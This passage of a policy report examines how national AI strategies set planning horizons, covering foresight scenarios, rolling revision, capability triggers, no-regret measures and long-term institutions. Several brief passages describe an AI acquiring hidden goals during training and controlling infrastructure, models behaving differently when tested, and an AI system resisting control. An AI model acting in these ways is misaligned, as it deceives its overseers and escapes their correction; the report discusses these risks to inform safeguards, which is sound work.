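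Singapore is the clearest case. Its first AI strategy, in 2019, described what the country should achieve by 2030, 11 years away. The second, in December 2023, covered the next three to five years. The authorities said they would keep reviewing it to "respond to fast-moving developments in AI across domains" (Malay Mail, 2023). In the foreword to the 2026 update, the government wrote that it had known in 2023 that "the ground would keep shifting". The update has ten refreshed priorities, according to *Update to Singapore's National AI Strategy*, a factsheet from the digital ministry, MDDI.

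The Singapore government said it revised the strategy because of the pace of change. It is reasonable to infer that the pace also led officials to choose a shorter period. The same party was in power throughout, so a change of government can't explain the shift from 11 years to between three and five.

Elsewhere there is less evidence that governments shorten their plans because AI moves fast. If they generally did, AI strategies should be shorter than strategies on slower-moving subjects. Major government strategies tend to run for three to five years, according to the OECD, so Singapore's current strategy is a typical length. Four of the seven Chinese, British and Canadian plans had horizons of at least eight years.

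Many governments instead keep a distant date and revise often. Only 19% of the 27 national digital strategies that the OECD assessed in 2021 were still in place when it checked again for its 2024 report. *Assessing National Digital Strategies and their governance* (Gierten and Lesher, 2022) describes how Germany and Switzerland have treated their digital strategies as "living documents" and updated them frequently. Canada has similarly promised to keep reviewing its AI strategy, but without setting a date.

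Governments can revise their strategies often without reconsidering their priorities. The top three digital priorities that governments reported to the OECD in 2023 were digital government, connectivity and skills, the same three as in 2016. Those may still be the right priorities, but a government could publish a new AI strategy every two years and leave out the same slow-building risk each time.

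A short plan can also be too short for some protections, even with regular updates. Passing a law or training inspectors doesn't get quicker because AI is moving fast. The window has to cover the time needed to build a protection plus the interval between plans. Singapore updated its strategy after two and a half years. At that interval, a five-year window leaves room for protections that take up to two and a half years to build, while a three-year window leaves room only for those that take up to six months.

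The speed of AI development is therefore a better reason to shorten the action window than the assessment window. Officials who can't predict what AI will be able to do in 2036 can still ask which preparations would take ten years. Some governments study the longer term, but their findings may not reach their plans. Azin and Zandhessami (2025), in *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies*, cite research that attributes this to a mismatch between long foresight horizons and short policy cycles, and to the separation of the officials who study the future from those who carry out policy.

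### Rivalry

A government that believes it is in a race wants results before its competitor gets them. If the first country to master a technology keeps most of the advantage, success in 2035 is worth little to a government that expects its rival to succeed in 2030.

The American action plan of July 2025 is titled "Winning the Race", and RAND describes it as an outline of "short- and medium-term steps" for preserving American advantages in AI. The idea of a race could plausibly explain why the plan concentrates on the near future, but so could the recent change of president or the plan's 180-day deadline.

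NATO, the Western military alliance, gave rivalry as a reason for setting a short deadline. In 2025 it published the summary of a plan under which members would bring new technologies into use within 24 months of identifying a need. Kraus quotes the plan's aim to "win the technology adoption race" and its argument that the allies should accept some risks in how they buy and approve technology. The plan covers more than AI and belongs to an alliance, not a country, but it is rare for a document to state this reason.

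Most national strategies aim to make the country a leader in AI, but they cover very different periods, so rivalry does not always lead to a near vision date. China's State Council gave the country 13 years to take the lead, and British ministers allowed ten for a similar ambition. Competition seems more likely to shorten the deadlines for particular actions, such as building data centres or buying military systems, than to bring forward the year by which a country hopes to lead.

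Rivalry can directly narrow the range of risks a strategy covers, because some protections take time that a government thinks it doesn't have. The American plan has a section on removing "red tape and onerous regulation" and warns against smothering AI in bureaucracy at an early stage. But competition also draws attention to other risks, particularly dependence on foreign suppliers, and the same plan funds research on controlling AI systems. When fear of a rival leads a government to put off safeguards, extending the strategy to 2050 would not help, because the government would be just as afraid of losing the race in the next few years.

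## Ways to plan for risks beyond the window

Besides setting a later end date, governments can study several possible futures, revise plans on a schedule, tie action to what AI can do, favour measures that help in any future, or make a permanent body responsible for the long term. There is little evidence that any of these has changed a decision on AI, and most of that evidence concerns institutes that test current models.

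### Foresight exercises

Foresight practitioners describe several possible futures so that officials can check whether a plan would hold up in each, whereas forecasters try to predict what will happen. A foresight exercise requires experts and some months of work, but no new law.

*From Plausible Tomorrows to Prompt Action on AI* (Gomes, Aartsma and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Dutch national security from the Clingendael Institute, a think tank in The Hague, describes three futures, each three to five years away. In the first, freely available AI models give more power to both states and criminals. In the second, AI agents spread into and disrupt every part of life. In the third, the world splits into blocs and the European Union depends more heavily on foreign technology. Gomes and colleagues estimated how each future would affect six Dutch security interests, then focused their recommendations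 on threats that appear in all three, such as hostile actors using AI to destabilise Europe's information environment.

Despite its short horizon, the exercise covers a slow-building risk, dependence on foreign suppliers. But Gomes and colleagues extrapolated from trends in narrow AI and explicitly excluded more advanced technologies, which ruled out most transformative risks before the workshop began. Concentrating on threats common to every scenario can have a similar effect, because it leaves out any catastrophe that occurs in only one scenario.

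The British scenarios for 2030 have a similar horizon but cover a much wider range. When the Government Office for Science first developed them in 2023, it consulted more than 70 experts and picked five factors that were important and uncertain, such as AI's capabilities and safety. Two extreme outcomes for each factor gave 32 combinations. Officials removed the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The June 2026 update uses much the same method but adds effects on jobs as a sixth factor.

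In one of the new scenarios, people override AI systems less and less often and gradually lose influence over decisions. In another, the leading AI system acquires hidden goals during training and controls critical infrastructure by 2030. National strategies with the same end date as these scenarios usually omit both dangers. The scenarios include them because officials set out to stretch policymakers' assumptions and did not estimate how likely each future was.

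Like any plan with a fixed end date, the scenarios cover a shorter period as that date approaches. The 2026 edition covers less than five years, compared with seven in the 2023 edition, although a briefer outlook to 2040 partly makes up for this.

The OECD has also worked on longer periods. Its *AI's potential futures* summarises a report that urges governments to invest more in foresight, so that they can influence trends before they become difficult or impossible to reverse. The ten priority risks include the concentration of power and AI systems whose objectives don't match human intentions. The OECD also proposes ten actions, including clear liability rules and more safety research, but its members don't have to adopt them.

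A later paper, *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), sets out four scenarios, from stalled to accelerated progress. According to the OECD, the paper contributed to the safety assessment in the International AI Safety Report 2026, so the effect was on another advisory document rather than on a government's decision.

### Whether anyone acts on foresight

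Many governments already use some foresight when they write AI strategies. Azin and Zandhessami found that 80% of the strategies they studied used expert panels, 65% used horizon scanning (a systematic search for early signs of change) and 55% used scenarios. They counted a method even when a strategy used it without naming it, so these figures may be too high.

They then scored the link between each pair of elements from one to three. A pair got one point if both elements merely appeared in the same document and three if the drafters explained how one served the other. Technology roadmaps were strongly linked to research funding. Workshops with the public were weakly linked to regulation, as were economic goals to longer-term methods such as scenarios. These scores suggest that governments use foresight more for funding decisions than for regulation.

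Azin and Zandhessami's sample size and percentages should be treated with caution. They give their sample as "15-20" strategies, although their table lists 20. They also report that 78% of strategies strongly linked scientific leadership to expert panels, but 78% of 20 is 15.6, which is not a whole number. Some percentages may come from subsets of the sample, but they do not say so. Their claim that foresight loses influence over time, which they call "anticipatory decay", is plausible, but they examined the documents at only one point in time, so they could not measure a decline.

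An older study found that technology foresight significantly influenced research priorities in several European countries but had little effect on regulation or the design of institutions. Another found that innovation policy worked better where foresight was part of planning, though capable governments may simply be better at both foresight and innovation policy.

Officials can ignore an exercise that gives nobody a duty to act. In 2016 the British government rehearsed its response to an influenza pandemic in Exercise Cygnus, and it had not finished acting on many of the lessons when Covid-19 arrived. The Government Office for Science reports that there is regular demand for its AI scenarios and that departments have used them to stress-test policies, but it does not name a policy that changed as a result in either the foreword or the summary.

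A government could reduce this problem by requiring each department to state in writing which of its plans fail in which scenario, and to either change those plans or explain why not. This would show parliament who had considered a risk and decided not to act on it, though it would not force a minister to agree.

### Britain's promise of horizon scanning

In its AI strategy of September 2021, the UK government promised to set up horizon scanning within six months to make officials more aware of AI safety. The promise appears in the table at the front of the strategy but not among the ten numbered actions that close the governance chapter. The closest of those actions made the Office for AI, a small government unit, responsible for coordinating the assessment of long-term risks. The strategy doesn't specify a budget for the horizon scanning or say who would lead it.

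The promise is hard to trace after that. In March 2023, a year after the deadline, ministers published a white paper on AI regulation that again listed horizon scanning among the functions central government should provide. The same year, the Government Office for Science developed its first scenarios and the government founded the institute that tests advanced models. The technology department later absorbed the Office for AI. The AI Council, an expert group whose role the strategy had promised to "renew and strengthen", has closed.

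By 2026 Britain had much of what ministers had promised. The Government Office for Science produced the new scenarios with the AI Security Institute and the technology department, which also keeps a register of AI risks that includes loss of control. But these came later than promised and from different bodies. The release of ChatGPT and the 2023 international summit are more likely causes than the 2021 promise, which was a line in a table.

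### Rolling revision

A rolling plan, whose end date moves later with each revision, needs a fixed review date, staff to do the work, and a rule that each revision must extend the period covered.

Governments already plan spending on a rolling basis. The US defence department updates its five-year spending programme every year, and the British government now plans to hold a spending review every two years, each setting departments' budgets for at least three years. Departments therefore get new figures before the old ones run out. If an AI strategy were updated at each of these reviews, it would also avoid the months when officials know their budget only until the following March.

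None of the national AI strategies compared earlier works this way, so how this approach affects the coverage of risks is unknown. Azin and Zandhessami report that the four strategies with the best-connected parts, those of Finland, Canada, Britain and Germany, all had reviews, typically every 12 to 24 months. This is doubtful for at least Canada and Britain. They write that Canada refreshes its strategy every two years, but the first update took five. They also write that Britain has a formal review cycle, but its 2021 strategy set no review date.

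Rolling revision weakens accountability if ministers can avoid missing a target by postponing it each time they revise the plan, for example from 2031 to 2032. A sensible compromise would be to roll forward only the period over which officials look for risks and keep the deadlines for particular actions fixed. In 2028, a government using this approach would look for risks up to 2038, but would still have to explain why a testing centre due in 2027 had not opened.

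Regular revision also gives officials a routine chance to add a risk without waiting for a scandal or a new government. Whether they use it depends on the instructions for the review. If these cover only progress towards existing goals, a risk left out of the first edition can stay out of the strategy for years.

### Capability triggers

A capability trigger commits a government to act when AI reaches a measured level of ability, rather than on a set date. It requires a test that tracks the danger, access to the newest models, and a response that officials have already prepared and have the legal power to carry out.

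Suppose a government is worried about AI that can complete, without help, hacking projects that would take a skilled person a month, or about 160 working hours. It plans to respond by having hospitals and water companies disconnect their most critical controls from the internet, which takes 15 months. If the length of the tasks that AI can complete doubles every five months, the pace that a British minister reported for cyber tasks in September 2026, it will double three times during those 15 months, growing eightfold. The government therefore has to start this work when AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 20 hours (160 ÷ 8).

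In general, if D is the dangerous task length, L the lead time and d the doubling time, the trigger should be no higher than:

D ÷ 2^(L/d)

The result depends heavily on the speed of progress. The Government Office for Science cites estimates of the length of software tasks that leading models could complete about half the time. The estimated length rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling roughly every three months. At that pace, the trigger in the example falls from 20 hours to five.

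| Time needed to respond | Trigger if length doubles every 5 months | Trigger if length doubles every 3 months |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 70 hours | 40 hours |
| 15 months | 20 hours | 5 hours |
| 30 months | 2.5 hours | 9 minutes |

Triggers suit responses that a government can carry out quickly. If it needs 30 months to pass a law and recruit inspectors, the right trigger may be an ability that AI already has, so those steps have to begin without waiting for a trigger. Testing also takes time. If officials first see a model five months after its developer has it running, they should lower a 20-hour trigger to ten hours.

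No government seems to have adopted a trigger of this kind in its national AI strategy. The EU's AI Act comes closest in law. It places extra duties on the developers of models with "high-impact capabilities", and presumes that a model has them if training took more than 10^25 computing operations. This threshold measures the computing used in training rather than what the model can do. Clingendael expects such thresholds to become useless before long, because developers keep finding ways to build equally powerful models with less computing. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its test results, so the law allows a true capability trigger.

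At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, more than two dozen governments agreed to work on identifying thresholds at which the risks from advanced AI would be severe without safeguards. Several companies have gone further and written policies that require stronger protections once a model reaches a stated ability. Some of them added their 2025 safeguards against biological weapons under these policies. This is good evidence that a threshold can change a decision, though the companies both set the thresholds and judged whether their own models had reached them.

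People can also change a trigger when it becomes inconvenient. OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025 so it could adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. Governments face the same temptation. Sweden's pension system has an automatic brake that slows the growth of pensions when the system's liabilities exceed its assets. When the brake was about to operate for the first time, after the 2008 financial crisis, parliament changed the formula to spread out the effect. The weakened brake still left pensions lower in 2010 than they would have been without it.

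Measurement may be the harder problem for AI because, unlike pension liabilities, AI models can increasingly distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently when tested. A trigger also covers only the danger its designers thought of. For example, a trigger based on hacking ability would not respond to a ministry's growing dependence on a supplier. A limit on the number of services per supplier would address that dependence, and officials could check it without access to any model.

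### Measures worth taking in any future

A "no-regret" measure is one a government would be glad to have taken however AI developed. To choose such measures, a government must consider several scenarios and estimate costs honestly, but it does not need agreement on which future is most likely. This approach therefore avoids the disputes over forecasts that make it hard to agree on long-term investment in AI safety.

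In November 2025, Michael Mazarr and Anca Agachi of RAND surveyed existing AI strategies, set out six archetypal strategies the United States might follow, and ended with several no-regret steps as the first foundations of a comprehensive strategy. Starting with these steps lets officials begin work before the country has agreed on what it wants from AGI.

Frelinger and Mueller (2026), also at RAND, develop the idea in more detail in *The AGI Rideout Strategy*. They propose measures to avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course its development takes, and to keep as many options open as possible. They don't aim to win the race or slow it. Their plan would make the AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter rivals' AI-enabled weapons. A government might regret the second measure, since a rival may respond by building more weapons.

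Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, argues that resilience can also be a competitive advantage. He starts from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", that serious failures are inevitable in complex systems whose parts depend tightly on one another. AI agents add speed and unpredictability to systems that already have this weakness. In Jackson's view, a country's success therefore depends on how much of AI's benefit remains after the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption.

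For example, one country might adopt AI at once, gaining $100 billion a year and losing $40 billion of it to such incidents. A second country starts two years later and gains the same amount each year, but loses only $20 billion of it. The first is ahead until year eight, when both have accumulated $480 billion, and the second leads from then on. If the second country's precautions cost it $10 billion a year, it doesn't catch up until year 14.

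Jackson's argument could appeal to a government that sees AI as a race, because it presents safety as a way to win. It is weaker as evidence, because his four scenarios are hypothetical, all assume large benefits from AI, and he sets aside who within a country gains and who loses. The example also shows that the advantage may arrive after most strategies have expired.

"No-regret" measures would usually be more accurately called "low-regret", because almost all of them use money or staff time that a government could use elsewhere. Selecting only measures that help in every future also biases the choice toward those such as disclosure rules and independent audits. It would exclude a plan to shut down an AI system that resists control, which would be useful in only one of the five British scenarios but may be worth having because the harm in that scenario could be severe.

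### Institutions for the long term

A permanent body can keep working on a risk after the minister who was interested in it has left. The body needs a budget, a legal basis and some way to make others respond.

Finland's parliament set up a Committee for the Future in 1993 and made it permanent in 2000. Once in each parliamentary term, the government submits a report on the country's long-term future, and the committee, made up of ordinary members of parliament, prepares parliament's reply. It rarely handles bills. The committee took an early interest in AI, and in 2021 its members questioned the language model GPT-3 at a hearing. It is hard to identify a Finnish decision on AI that the committee's work changed. Its influence may be less direct, since members take what they learn to other committees and sometimes into government.

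A 2015 Welsh law requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their actions and established a Future Generations Commissioner. The commissioner can review a body's decisions and make recommendations that the body must respond to, but cannot overrule it. In 2019 the first minister cancelled a motorway near Newport that the commissioner had strongly criticised. He cited its cost and environmental damage, so the commissioner may have had some influence, though nobody can say how much. There is no comparable case for AI, and the British government keeps many of the relevant powers, including those over data protection and national security.

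Government institutes that test AI models have the clearest effect. In 2025, British and American government testers found weaknesses in OpenAI's products and safeguards, and the company fixed them. However, this testing covered present-day products, and the British institute still depends on companies' cooperation for access. Its staff helped to write the 2030 scenarios and are well placed to warn of later dangers, but the usefulness of their warnings depends on how the department that receives them responds.

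Governments can also close such bodies or change their purpose. In 2001, Israel's parliament created a Commission for Future Generations, which could comment on bills and ask for time to study them. Some members came to think the commission interfered too much, and parliament appointed no successor when the first commissioner's term ended in 2006. Hungary's commissioner for future generations, who took office in 2008, could investigate complaints and intervene against environmental damage. Within four years, a reform had reduced the post to a deputy in the general ombudsman's office. Both bodies had more power to obstruct than Finland's committee, which has survived for over 30 years. Two cases are limited evidence, but they suggest that politicians have a reason to remove a long-term body if it has enough authority to be effective.

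A legal basis helps only if funding continues. In 1972, the US Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment to advise members on the likely effects of new technologies. Congress stopped funding the office in 1995 without repealing the law that created it.
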